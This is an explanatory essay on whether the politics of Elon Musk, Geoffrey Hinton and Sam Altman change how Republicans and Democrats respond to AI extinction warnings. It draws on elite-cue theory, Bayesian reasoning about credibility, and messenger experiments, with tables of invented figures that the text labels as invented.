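# How the Politics of Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman Shape Partisan Responses to AI Risk Warnings

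## The warnings, the people who gave them and the question of party

An extinction warning is a public claim that advanced artificial intelligence could kill humanity or permanently escape human control. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the best-known one on May 30, 2023. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

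The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* groups its signers by occupation, under "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is in the first group, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is in the second. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, is listed as a member of the House of Representatives, without his party. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) likewise introduced Hinton as a Turing Award winner and Altman as the leader of a major lab. Readers of either document had little reason to see the statement as Republican or Democratic.

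By the end of 2026, the politics of some people who warn about AI had become much clearer. Elon Musk had become the largest donor of the midterm elections, on the Republican side, and Hinton had called President Trump a felon in a newspaper interview. The question here is whether this matters to the people who hear the warnings. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat each read the Center's sentence today with Musk's name on it, with Hinton's, or with no name. Does the name change how readers respond, and does it move Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions?

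Hinton signed the warning, but Musk is not on the Center's list of signers, so the version attributed to him is fictional. Two co-founders of his company xAI did sign. Musk did join more than 1,100 technologists and researchers that spring in calling for a six-month halt to AI development.

### Content, messenger and party

The content effect is the change in opinion that a message causes when no speaker is named. The messenger effect is the further change caused by naming the speaker while keeping the words the same. The partisan messenger effect is the messenger effect among Republicans minus the messenger effect among Democrats. It is positive when naming the speaker helps the message more, or hurts it less, among Republicans than among Democrats, and negative when the reverse is true.

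Suppose, for example, researchers randomly split a large sample into four groups, show each a different version, and then ask whether the government should slow AI development. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group who agree.

| Version shown | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence at all | 40% | 45% |
| The sentence, no name | 48% | 55% |
| The sentence, signed by Musk | 53% | 47% |
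| The sentence, signed by Hinton | 44% | 58% |

The content effect is 8 points among Republicans and 10 among Democrats. Musk's name adds 5 points among Republicans and subtracts 8 among Democrats, so his partisan messenger effect, the Republican change minus the Democratic change, is 13 points. Hinton's name subtracts 4 points among Republicans and adds 3 among Democrats, so his partisan messenger effect is −7 points.

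Among people who saw Hinton's name, Democrats are 14 points more likely than Republicans to want a slowdown. Of those 14 points, 5 were there before anyone read anything, 2 come from the wording of the warning, and 7 come from Hinton's name. The unsigned version makes it possible to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the wording, which a poll that asks people what they think of "Geoffrey Hinton's warning" cannot do.

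A speaker is in-party if the listener sees them as belonging to the listener's own party, and out-party if the listener sees them as belonging to the other. Although Hinton is a British-Canadian who works in Toronto, he can be an out-party speaker to a Republican who has heard what he thinks of Trump. He is neither to a Republican who has never heard of him.

Backlash means that listeners move away from a position because a speaker they dislike holds it, which is a stronger claim than people often intend when they use the word. In the table, Democrats who saw Musk's name ended at 47% agreement, slightly above the 45% who agreed without reading anything. His name cancelled most of the sentence's persuasive effect, but it did not push agreement below the starting point. A figure of 41% would have been backlash. The difference matters to campaigners because recruiting an unpersuasive speaker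 wastes an opportunity, while recruiting one who provokes backlash does harm.

### The speakers

Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI. He has long warned about AI in vivid terms, most famously in the line that Afifi-Sabet (2026) used as a title, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas, said in September 2026 that Musk had told him AI has a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity (TMZ, *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%*, 2026).

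In 2023 Musk's politics were changing. He had supported Democrats until 2022, according to *Musk Downplays Support of Republican Candidates After Record Election Spending* (Jeyaretnam, 2026), and had not yet given the largest sums to Republicans. He gave $486 million for the 2026 elections, according to *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (Hindustan Times, 2026), and the Democrat who won the Texas Senate race used that money as a line of attack. Of all the people who warn about AI, Musk is the easiest to assign to a party, though he has tried to make his allegiance less clear, telling an interviewer two weeks after the Republicans lost, "I'm not MAGA."

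Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. His main worry is that he knows of no case in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, and he objects when critics treat this as a prediction. He told the *Guardian* in the autumn of 2026 that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious.

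Hinton never hid his politics, but they were not the focus of coverage in 2023. Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, reported that he called himself a "socialist" and disliked private ownership of "the means of computation". She also reported that he was ready to advise Senator Bernie Sanders, Musk and the White House, and that he said "I'm not a policy guy". It is hard to imagine anyone offering to advise all three now.

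By late 2026 Hinton was taking sides in American elections, at least as a spectator. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview with Scientific American, he accused Trump of doing everything he could to undermine American science. Asked what gave him optimism, he answered, "The midterms." He called Trump a "corrupt, senile felon" in the *Guardian* interview, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. Common Dreams is a progressive outlet, and it is unknown how many Republicans saw the remark. In March 2026 a column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, had called him the "godfather of AI" and given his risk estimate without mentioning his politics. So in late 2026, Republicans who follow the news closely may see Hinton as an out-party speaker, while other Republicans may see him as a famous scientist.

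Altman leads the company that makes ChatGPT. He signed the 2023 sentence while building the kind of system it warned about, and in September 2026 he endorsed a call for AI companies to slow down. He is the hardest of the three to place politically because he donated to Democrats before 2023 and gave $1 million to the fund for Trump's second inauguration, so either party could claim or disown him. The attacks on him in late 2026 were mostly about money. Sanders asked in a Senate speech on December 2 whether Americans should trust Altman, Musk and other technology billionaires to put public safety first, as IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reported. Hinton said more bluntly that Altman and Musk understand the risks and "they'd rather have the money", a remark that Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* took from the *Guardian* interview.

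Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, signed in 2023 and has spoken of a 25% chance that AI development goes "really, really badly". In an essay of September 12, 2026, he called on companies to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable, and by December he had announced that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model. His message and commercial position are both close to Altman's.

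### Why party might matter here

Most Americans already know roughly where their party stands on taxes or abortion, but in 2023 they had no such guide on AI risk. When an issue is new, people may rely on elite cues, which are signals from prominent people or parties about what to think, instead of working the issue out themselves. The political scientist John Zaller built a well-known model of public opinion around this reliance. If his model applies to AI risk, the first famous people to speak about extinction could have had unusual influence, and a change in how the public saw them could have changed how it saw the danger.

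In the autumn of 2026, lawmakers were still divided over AI within their parties as well as between them, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that emergency regulation would mean losing the race with China, while Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session on AI. Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, wanted a ban on superintelligent systems, while other Democrats preferred safety reviews or mandatory reporting. Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, spoke at the same conference on AI risk in Washington that September (Digital Journal, *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment*, 2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI*, judged that neither party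 had tried to use voters' distrust of the AI labs to its advantage before the midterms.

That openness may not last. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. After the Democrats won control of Congress in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that a pause on advanced AI should be at the top of her party's agenda from the first day. Musk replied "It's a Brave New World", according to Rediff's *Brave new world* (2026), a comment that gives partisans little cue in either direction.

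All of this makes the idea plausible, but it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, Musk's partisan messenger effect should have been small in 2023 and clearly positive by late 2026. Hinton's should have drifted below zero, mainly among people who know his views on Trump, and Altman's should have stayed near zero throughout.

There are decent reasons to expect a smaller effect than this. The newness of the issue could also weaken the effect, because a voter who does not think of AI as a party matter may hear Musk's warnings about extinction as an engineer's opinion and disregard his donations. Republicans also receive conflicting signals from their own side, since the party's biggest donor says that AI might destroy humanity and its president says that the country is in good hands. The hypothesis does not predict which of the two they will follow, though I would guess that a sitting president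 usually has more influence than a donor.

The same behavior has rival explanations. A Republican who rejects an extinction warning may dislike the regulation that tends to come with it and would reject an unsigned version just as firmly, which is a difference in content effects. Or the listener may distrust the speaker for reasons unrelated to party. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that Republicans in Congress who dismissed the warnings in September 2026 did so because they considered them a money grab by the AI companies. That is a messenger effect, but it would apply to Altman and Amodei however they voted, and a Democrat with a low opinion of technology companies could share it.

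### What kinds of evidence exist

The best test would be the four-group experiment described above, with real names and a large sample of both parties. Few studies come close, because few name Musk, Hinton or Altman as the source of an AI warning. The available evidence is therefore mostly indirect and of several kinds.

Political scientists have run many experiments that attribute the same policy or message to different speakers. These isolate the messenger's effect well, but the speakers are usually politicians and the topic is rarely AI, so applying the results here requires an argument that they carry over. Message tests on AI cover the right topic, but most compare wordings and leave out the speaker. Surveys in which Republicans and Democrats rate Musk, Hinton and Altman come closer to the right people, but a low rating does not establish that a listener discounts the man's warnings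 about extinction, since someone can loathe Musk and agree with him.

Musk's move into Republican politics is something like a natural experiment, a real event that changes one factor for some people and not for others. His party label changed while his warnings stayed much the same. But AI and the news about it also changed enormously over those years, so a shift in opinion after 2022 has many possible causes. The same problem affects any comparison of party opinion on AI before and after a speaker's intervention. Congress's treatment of Altman and Hinton is better documented than the responses of ordinary voters, but members of Congress have to consider donors, staff and party leaders, and they know far more than most voters about who is on whose side.

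## Why the speaker might matter: elite cue theory

Most voters know much less than members of Congress about who is on whose side. Zaller based his theory of public opinion on such differences in attention in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his view, people rarely have a finished opinion on every issue. They pick up arguments from politicians, journalists and other prominent people, keep some of them, and use those to form an answer when a pollster asks. The speaker's party matters because it affects which arguments a listener keeps.

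### Receive, accept, sample

Political scientists call Zaller's model RAS, after its three steps of receiving, accepting and sampling.

Receiving a message means coming across it and understanding it. People who follow politics closely receive far more political messages than others.

When people accept a message, they store it as what Zaller calls a consideration, a reason to lean one way or the other. They tend to reject messages that clash with their values or their party, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a one-page teaching sheet, lists this condition as the resistance axiom. A Democrat who does not know that Musk funds Republicans has no partisan reason to reject his warning. Attention to politics therefore exposes people to more messages and also equips them to reject the ones that come from the other side.

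Sampling happens when someone asks for an opinion. People answer from the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind first. The graduate students' notes in Wikisum's *Zaller* compare the mind to a bucket from which a person scoops a handful off the top. They give the probability of a liberal answer as L/(L + C), where L and C are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations available. By the same rule, someone with four reasons to slow AI down and six reasons not to will favor a slowdown about 40% of the time. If that person accepts one more warning, the figure rises to 5/11, or about 45%. A single warning seldom converts anyone, but it shifts the odds of each later answer. Its effect is largest just after the person hears it, which is a reason for caution about experiments that ask for an opinion a minute after showing the message.

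Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, writes Zaller's first two steps as a single formula:

chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

The table applies the formula to four people who might hear Musk warn about extinction. All the numbers are invented, though the 0.9 and 0.1 probabilities of receiving the warning follow an example from Zaller.

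| Listener | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican who follows politics closely | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Democrat who follows politics closely | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Republican who ignores politics | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Democrat who ignores politics | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4% |

The parties differ by 36 points among people who follow politics and not at all among people who ignore it, because people who ignore politics do not connect Musk with a party. But Musk is far more famous than most people who comment on policy, so 0.1 is probably too low for the chance that inattentive people receive his warning. If that chance is 0.6, their chance of changing their opinion rises to 24%, and a Democrat who ignores politics becomes more than twice as likely to change as one who reads about it every day. Zaller similarly thought that very intense campaigns had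 the most influence on the least informed.

Neither chance in the formula can fall below zero, so a Democrat who rejects Musk's warning keeps the same opinion as before. Backlash requires something more, such as a Democratic politician answering Musk with an argument that the listener accepts. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, had already extended the model to cases like this, in which two opposing messages reach the public at once and people respond to either or both.

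Elite cue theory can apply to Musk even though he has never run for office. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, wrote that citizens facing a confusing number of issues often adopt the positions of the political figures they trust most. He assumed that these were mostly party leaders but allowed that they could also be recognized voices of the left or right, such as the singer Bono and the radio host Rush Limbaugh.

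### How well the model has held up

Zaller's best evidence comes from the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. The two groups should have moved in the same direction if liberals had simply thought the war through. Zaller argues that the antiwar message was still faint and reached only people who paid the closest attention, while the louder pro-war message reached everyone else.

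Zaller also cites opinion on the budget deficit. In 2007, with George W. Bush in office, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important. By 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to. The gap was largest among the best informed in both years. He concedes that these polls don't directly show what people heard, but it is hard to think of a principle that would make the deficit matter only when the other party holds the White House.

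The model did worse in Canada. Before the 1988 election, the Conservatives backed a free trade agreement with the United States, and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed it. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested the model's steps one at a time using a survey of about 3,600 voters from that campaign. The receiving step worked as Zaller expected, since 65% of the most politically aware third knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30% of the least aware third. The accepting step did not, because among voters who knew the parties' positions, party and values shaped opinion on free trade no more strongly for the most aware than for the rest.

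Free trade, like AI risk, is technical and unfamiliar, so this result is relevant to the table above, where only attentive people show a party gap. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a fiercely fought campaign, anyone who receives the message can connect it to their own side. They also complain that Zaller's predictions depend on a message's intensity and familiarity, which nobody has defined well enough to stop researchers from choosing whichever description fits the result afterwards.

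Enns objects to the receiving step. Suppose the news carries 20 liberal messages on an issue and 10 conservative ones. Someone with a 0.9 chance of receiving each message will hear nine times as many as someone with a 0.1 chance, but two thirds of what each hears will be liberal. If people respond to the balance of the messages they hear rather than the number, attentive and inattentive people should change their minds together, as Enns found they did on Vietnam and defense spending. If he is right, inattentive Americans should change their views on AI risk at about the same time as attentive ones.

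Zaller now thinks his 1992 book overstated the influence of elites. In it, he gave scientifically minded experts the leading role in starting new issues, but he now gives that role to activists and interest groups who fight for a place inside a party. He also says that politicians often choose their positions by guessing what voters will want at the next election, so a senator who warns about AI may be following public fear as much as creating it. The change in his view of experts matters more for Hinton, because a scientist whose warnings no party repeats may reach few people who do not already read about AI.

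### Why a listener would follow a speaker

Zaller's formula includes the chance that a person accepts a message but does not explain why the speaker's party should raise or lower it. Political scientists and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which can produce the same poll result but differ in what would make the effect disappear.

The political scientist Arthur Lupia treats cues as shortcuts. Voters want to reach the position they would hold if they had time to study the issue, and knowing who supports a proposal helps them get there with little effort. Lupia's best-known case is a 1988 California ballot with five rival insurance measures. Voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which one the insurance industry wanted, voted much like well-informed people. They could use the industry's position without liking the industry, because they only had to know what it stood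 to gain.

If people use cues as shortcuts, they should rely on them less once they know the details. Tappin and Mckay (2026) tested this in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence* and found that giving people policy details weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. On this evidence, a Democrat who dismisses Musk's warning probably lacks information and is not just failing to think hard enough.

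Others think that people follow their party out of loyalty. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen argued that partisans back what their group backs, even when the policy conflicts with their usual values, and sincerely believe they are judging the policy on its content. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that presidents and presidential candidates can change their supporters' opinions on major issues, but that the supporters give these new opinions little weight when they vote. As Zaller summarizes it, "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." A Republican might agree with Musk about AI in a survey because Musk is on the Republican side, but never call a senator or change a vote over it.

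Partisans are also loyal to their party rather than to the individual speaker. Musk funds Republican campaigns, but Trump leads the party, and the two have sent different signals about AI. If loyalty moves Republicans, Musk's influence should shrink or vanish when a survey reminds them of Trump's position. Republicans who use Musk's view as a shortcut for judging AI risk have less reason to react this way, since Trump's confidence reveals little about the technology that Musk would not know.

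In the 1950s, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale divided a speaker's credibility into expertise (whether the speaker knows the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker is willing to tell it). Hinton, Altman and Musk differ on both. Hinton has scientific expertise and no company to promote. Altman sees the most advanced models before almost anyone else, but has a great deal of money at stake. Musk has run technology companies for decades, but owns a competitor of Altman's. Hovland's definition does not include party, so party can affect credibility only by changing how trustworthy, or perhaps how expert, a listener thinks the speaker is. For example, a Democrat may agree that Musk understands AI but doubt that he is being honest about it.

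The political scientist Stephen Nicholson has argued that leaders of the other party push people away more reliably than leaders of their own party attract them. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalyzed a set of experiments and found that a party's endorsement raised support for a policy among its own members and lowered it among opponents.

That result does not transfer directly to extinction warnings. Experiments on party cues usually present a policy without an argument for it, so any drop in support below the unsigned version counts as backlash. A warning also contains a persuasive claim, so a speaker can make it much less effective than an unsigned version and still leave people more worried than before, as Musk did among Democrats in the introduction's invented example.

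*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT changed people's minds 28% less after they saw a notice that it was biased against their party, illustrated with a photograph of Altman beside a politician from the other side. These people also wrote longer and more argumentative replies, whereas people who had simply discounted the source would probably have written less. Their behavior fits party loyalty better than a mental shortcut, although the source was a chatbot and the subject was economics.

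### Warnings against the speaker's own interest

People tend to believe an admission more readily than a boast, and the political scientist Randall Calvert explained in the 1980s why this is reasonable. If an adviser is known to favor building a bridge, you learn little when they recommend it, because they would have done so anyway. You learn a lot if they recommend against it, because the evidence must have been strong enough to overcome their bias. A biased adviser can therefore be more useful than a neutral one, if you know which way the bias runs.

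Bayes' theorem, the rule for how evidence should change a probability, makes the point exact. You multiply your initial odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a Republican and a Democrat both think there is a 20% chance that AI could cause human extinction, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). Both hear Musk's warning and think there is a 60% chance he would give it if the danger were real, but they disagree about how likely he would be to give it if the danger were not real.

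- The Republican thinks Musk is sincere and would then give the warning only 20% of the time. The warning is three times likelier if the danger is real. The odds become 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43%.
- The Democrat suspects that Musk also likes attention and wants to slow his competitors, so he would give the warning 50% of the time even without a real danger. The warning is only 1.2 times likelier if the danger is real. The odds become 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, which is a probability of 0.30/1.30, or 23%.

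They began in the same place, heard the same words and used the same rule, and they are now 20 points apart. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If they later hear a second, independent warning and judge it in the same way, the Republican goes to 69% and the Democrat to 26%. (The warnings do have to be independent. The people who signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence were endorsing one text, and many of them know each other.)

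Backlash is harder to explain with this arithmetic. The Democrat would end below 20% only if they thought Musk was less likely to warn when the danger is real than when it is not. If they think he would warn 40% of the time when it is real and 50% of the time when it is not, the ratio is 0.8 and they end at 17%. Someone who thinks Musk says the opposite of what he knows could believe this, but that is a much stronger claim than that he is self-interested.

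Calvert's argument is hard to apply when listeners disagree about what serves the speaker's interest, as they may with Altman. A listener who thinks that frightening the public is bad for OpenAI's business might suppose that Altman would warn 30% of the time if the danger were real and only 5% of the time if it were not. That ratio of 6 would raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 20% to 60%, a larger rise than for the Republican who trusted Musk. But a listener who thinks that talk of extinction makes the product sound powerful, or brings rules that keep out smaller competitors, will use a ratio close to 1 and barely change their estimate. Both listeners are applying Calvert's reasoning correctly. A Republican and a Democrat could easily agree on whether warnings serve Altman's interest.

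In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) model a speaker's persuasiveness as how unexpected the message is from that speaker multiplied by how reliable the listener thinks the speaker is. An unexpected message therefore doesn't persuade a listener who thinks the speaker is completely unreliable. In their experiment on immigration, leaders made a speech more persuasive only when they spoke against their party's line to their own supporters.

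A message surprises people only when it departs from what they expect of the speaker, and Musk has been saying for many years that AI is dangerous. His warnings are therefore not very surprising, even though they fit poorly with Trump's position and a donor who contradicts his own side's president ought to get some credit for it. Hinton's warning was a surprise when he left Google in 2023, but by 2026 he was well known for it.

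This doesn't prove that real partisans reason well. Bullock (2007) showed that Bayesian models can accommodate partisan bias, polarization and permanent disagreement, and concluded that Bayesian updating is therefore far from an ideal standard of rationality. The Republican and the Democrat are reasonable only if their opinions of Musk's motives are reasonable. His donations to Republicans are good evidence about whom he wants in Congress but weak evidence about whether he would invent a danger from AI. A Democrat who treats them as strong evidence about both is letting partisanship bias the likelihood ratio.

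### When listeners have the content

The main objection to all of these theories is that people often respond to a policy's content when they know it. In two experiments, Bullock (2011), *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, found that information about a policy affected attitudes at least as much as cues from party leaders did. If this holds generally, much apparent blind following comes from surveys that give people only a party label to go on.

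One reply comes from Bullock himself, who notes that people rarely have even a little information about policies. Another is that how much information matters depends on the political climate. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* reports two survey experiments, on drilling and immigration, in which party endorsements moved people more and substantive information moved them less when the parties were polarized. People in the polarized condition were also more confident in their opinions.

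It is also unclear how people use the information. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, summarizing Tappin and McKay's work, notes that some people may use the details of a policy to judge it, while others use them to work out what people like themselves are supposed to think. A Republican who learns that a bill would create a new federal agency has, in effect, also received a party cue.

I think the objection applies better to some warnings about AI risk than to others. The Center for AI Safety's sentence contains almost no argument, and voters cannot check whether extinction is likely, so the signatories' names are most of the evidence. Hinton's point that less intelligent things do not usually control more intelligent ones is a reason that listeners can consider without caring who gave it. AI risk was also not a clear party issue in the autumn of 2026, so content should matter more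 than it would on immigration. The messenger effect should therefore be large for a one-sentence statement and smaller for a warning that gives its reasons, and it should grow for both if the parties take opposing sides.

### What each account predicts for Musk, Hinton and Altman

The table shows the partisan messenger effect each account predicts for autumn 2026, when Musk was clearly a Republican donor and Hinton's remarks about Trump had been published. As before, a positive effect means the messenger helps the warning among Republicans.

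| Account | Musk | Hinton | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaller's model | Positive, mostly among people who follow politics | Near zero, but negative among people who know his views on Trump | Near zero |
| Shortcut | Positive, and smaller when the warning gives reasons | Near zero, with his name helping in both parties | Near zero, with the effect depending on what listeners think OpenAI gains |
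| Party loyalty | Positive because Republicans move toward him, and weaker once they hear Trump's view | Near zero unless Democrats adopt him as one of their own | Near zero |
| Credibility | Positive only as far as Republicans rate him more trustworthy | Near zero, with the largest gain of the three in both parties | Near zero, with his stake in OpenAI costing him in both parties |
| Backlash | Positive, with Democrats ending below people who read nothing | Negative, with Republicans who know his views on Trump ending below people who read nothing | Near zero |

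Every account in the table allows a positive result for Musk, so other evidence is needed to distinguish between them. To detect backlash, a study needs a group that reads no warning, because comparing signed and unsigned warnings cannot show whether anyone moved away from the warning's position. To test Zaller's model, it needs to measure, before participants read anything, how closely they follow politics.

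Hinton would make a better test case than Musk because most people know less about him. Researchers could introduce him to one group as a Nobel Prize winner and to another as a Nobel Prize winner who has called Trump a felon. His expertise and argument would be the same for both groups, so any difference in their responses would come from his politics. If Republicans in the second group lose confidence in his honesty and then discount the warning, that supports a partisan version of the credibility account. If they agree with the warning less but rate him just as honest, loyalty or backlash is a more likely explanation.

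Including Altman in the study helps show how much of the response to Musk is about his politics. Suppose that Musk's name lowers Democrats' support for a warning by 8 points. Without Altman, this would look like a reaction to a Republican donor. But if Altman's name lowers support by 6 points among the same Democrats, most of the drop for Musk is probably a reaction to rich men who own AI companies, and would have occurred even if he had never donated to Republicans.

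## Experiments that change who delivers a political message

Political scientists who run experiments that vary the speaker mostly use presidents talking about immigration, taxes or vaccines. The same design would work for Musk, Hinton or Altman.

### Three versions of one message

Researchers randomly assign the Republicans in a sample to three groups, and do the same with the Democrats. One group answers a question without reading anything, another first reads an unsigned message, and the third first reads the same message with the speaker's name on it. Because assignment is random, the groups differ on average only in what they read. The content effect is the unsigned-message result minus the no-message result, and the messenger effect is the signed-message result minus the unsigned-message result.

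In the introduction's invented figures, Musk had a partisan messenger effect of 13 points. The table uses invented figures for a more modest case, again measured by the share of people who want the government to slow AI development.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 44% | 50% |
| Unsigned message | 51% | 58% |
| Signed message | 54% | 56% |
| Content effect | +7 | +8 |
| Messenger effect | +3 | −2 |

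The partisan messenger effect is 3 − (−2) = 5 points.

Many studies leave out one of the groups. Without the unsigned message, researchers could only compare the signed message with no message, which gives an effect of 10 points for Republicans and 6 for Democrats. That 4-point gap understates the effect of the name, because the words themselves worked slightly better on Democrats. Without the group that reads nothing, researchers could mistake the Democrats' fall from 58% to 56% for backlash.

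### How many people the design needs

A real effect of 5 points is easy to miss. Any percentage from a random sample differs somewhat from the true figure, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a yes/no question it is at most 0.5/√n, where n is the number of people in the group. The partisan messenger effect combines four percentages, and independent errors add up as squares, so its standard error is:

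√(4 × 0.25/n) = 1/√n

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. To meet both conditions, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors away from zero, which is 1.96 for the 5% risk plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. For an effect of 5 points:

n = (2.8 / 0.05)² = 56² ≈ 3,100 people in each group

Four groups of that size make about 12,500 people. The required sample grows quickly as the effect shrinks.

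| True partisan messenger effect | People in each group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8,700 | 34,800 |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 12,500 |
| 10 points | 780 | 3,100 |
| 13 points | 460 | 1,900 |

Researchers would need about 3,100 people in total to detect a 5-point messenger effect among Republicans alone, a quarter as many as they would need to compare the parties. A poll of 1,000 partisans, with 250 in each of the four groups, can reliably detect a partisan messenger effect only if it is about 18 points or larger. The introduction's 13-point effect for Musk could therefore be real even if such a poll found no difference between the parties.

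These totals also leave out the people who read nothing. Including them brings the 5-point study to about 18,800 people, and a study testing Musk, Hinton and Altman together would need about 31,400. Researchers can reduce these numbers by averaging each person's answers to several questions, since that average varies less from person to person than a single yes-or-no answer.

### The same speech in two voices

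The study closest to the full design is the immigration experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues. Between October 16 and November 10, 2020, the researchers ran it with 13,099 participants, all recruited as Republicans or Democrats. They used a 2014 White House address by Obama and a 2019 one by Trump. Each president had proposed both protections for immigrants and tougher enforcement, so the researchers could take a pro-immigrant and an anti-immigrant excerpt from each address. Some participants heard the president's own recording, some heard an actor read the same words, and some heard nothing. All then answered 16 questions about immigration, and the researchers averaged the answers into an index.

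The table shows how far each speech moved that index, as a percentage of the index's starting level. A plus sign means the index moved toward the speech's position. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 10% level, the study's loosest standard.

| Speech | Republicans: words alone | Republicans: added by the president's voice | Democrats: words alone | Democrats: added by the president's voice |
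|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, anti-immigrant | +3.3* | +0.3 | +3.7* | −1.3 |
| Trump, pro-immigrant | +2.7* | +4.1* | +0.8 | −1.5 |
| Obama, anti-immigrant | +2.9* | +1.7 | +4.2* | +3.4* |
| Obama, pro-immigrant | +5.1* | −1.8 | +2.8* | −1.0 |

The words alone moved both parties in the speech's direction in all eight cases, and detectably in seven. The president's voice added a detectable amount only when he argued against his party's usual line to his own supporters. In those cases, it accounted for 60% of the total movement among Republicans and 44% among Democrats. The speeches were mostly emotional appeals and policy proposals with few figures, so new facts probably explain little of the movement.

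The partisan messenger effect is the Republicans' voice effect minus the Democrats'. For Trump's pro-immigrant speech, it is a little over 3 points on a 100-point index. Because index scores vary much less than yes/no answers, this is comparable to a shift of about 8 or 9 points on a yes/no question. For the other three speeches, the effect is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers introduced the actor's version as an excerpt from a presidential speech, so listeners knew that a president had said the words and could guess which one. The study therefore measures the effect of learning which president it was, which is probably smaller than the effect of adding a president's name to a text of unknown origin. An experiment that uses an unsigned AI warning would have the same problem if readers assumed it came from Musk.

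The study also tested whether merely hearing a president changes people's views. Some participants listened to Trump or Obama pardon a Thanksgiving turkey, and their opinions on immigration did not change. Famous speakers may therefore have little influence on an issue unless they talk about it.

### A name on a one-line question

*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) relied on Trump having supported both liberal and conservative versions of the same policies. The study assigned about 1,300 Americans to three groups. The control group gave its opinion on issues such as abortion, guns and health care. The liberal group first learned that Trump had taken the liberal side, and the conservative group learned that he had taken the conservative side. On the minimum wage, for example, the liberal group read that Trump supported raising it above $10 an hour and then answered the same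 question as the control group (BYU News, *Does political party trump ideology?*).

Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives, and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him, whether he backed a liberal or a conservative policy. Someone with firm conservative principles would be expected to resist when Trump backed a liberal policy. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty is a stronger motive than ideology.

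In Zaller's model, people who know little about politics are hard to reach because they rarely receive political messages. But everyone in this experiment received the message, and nobody needed to follow politics to know which party Trump led. People with little political knowledge also had fewer competing considerations in mind. Musk's name might have a similar effect on inattentive Republicans if they know he is on their side.

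The experiment measures how adding a name to a policy question, without an argument, affects people's answers. It therefore cannot show how much a name matters relative to reasons when people see both, as when they read a warning in which Hinton explains why he is worried.

### Endorsements during the pandemic

The largest body of evidence comes from research on COVID-19 messages. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports 10 experiments with 85,191 respondents, run between 2020 and 2022 in collaboration with medical and public health officials. The experiments compared endorsements by named people, official guidance or mandates, and factual information.

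In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, 14,946 people read a description of a safe, free, fast-tracked vaccine. Some also read that a particular person or institution had endorsed it, while a control group read only the description. Roughly two thirds of the control group said they were likely to get the vaccine.

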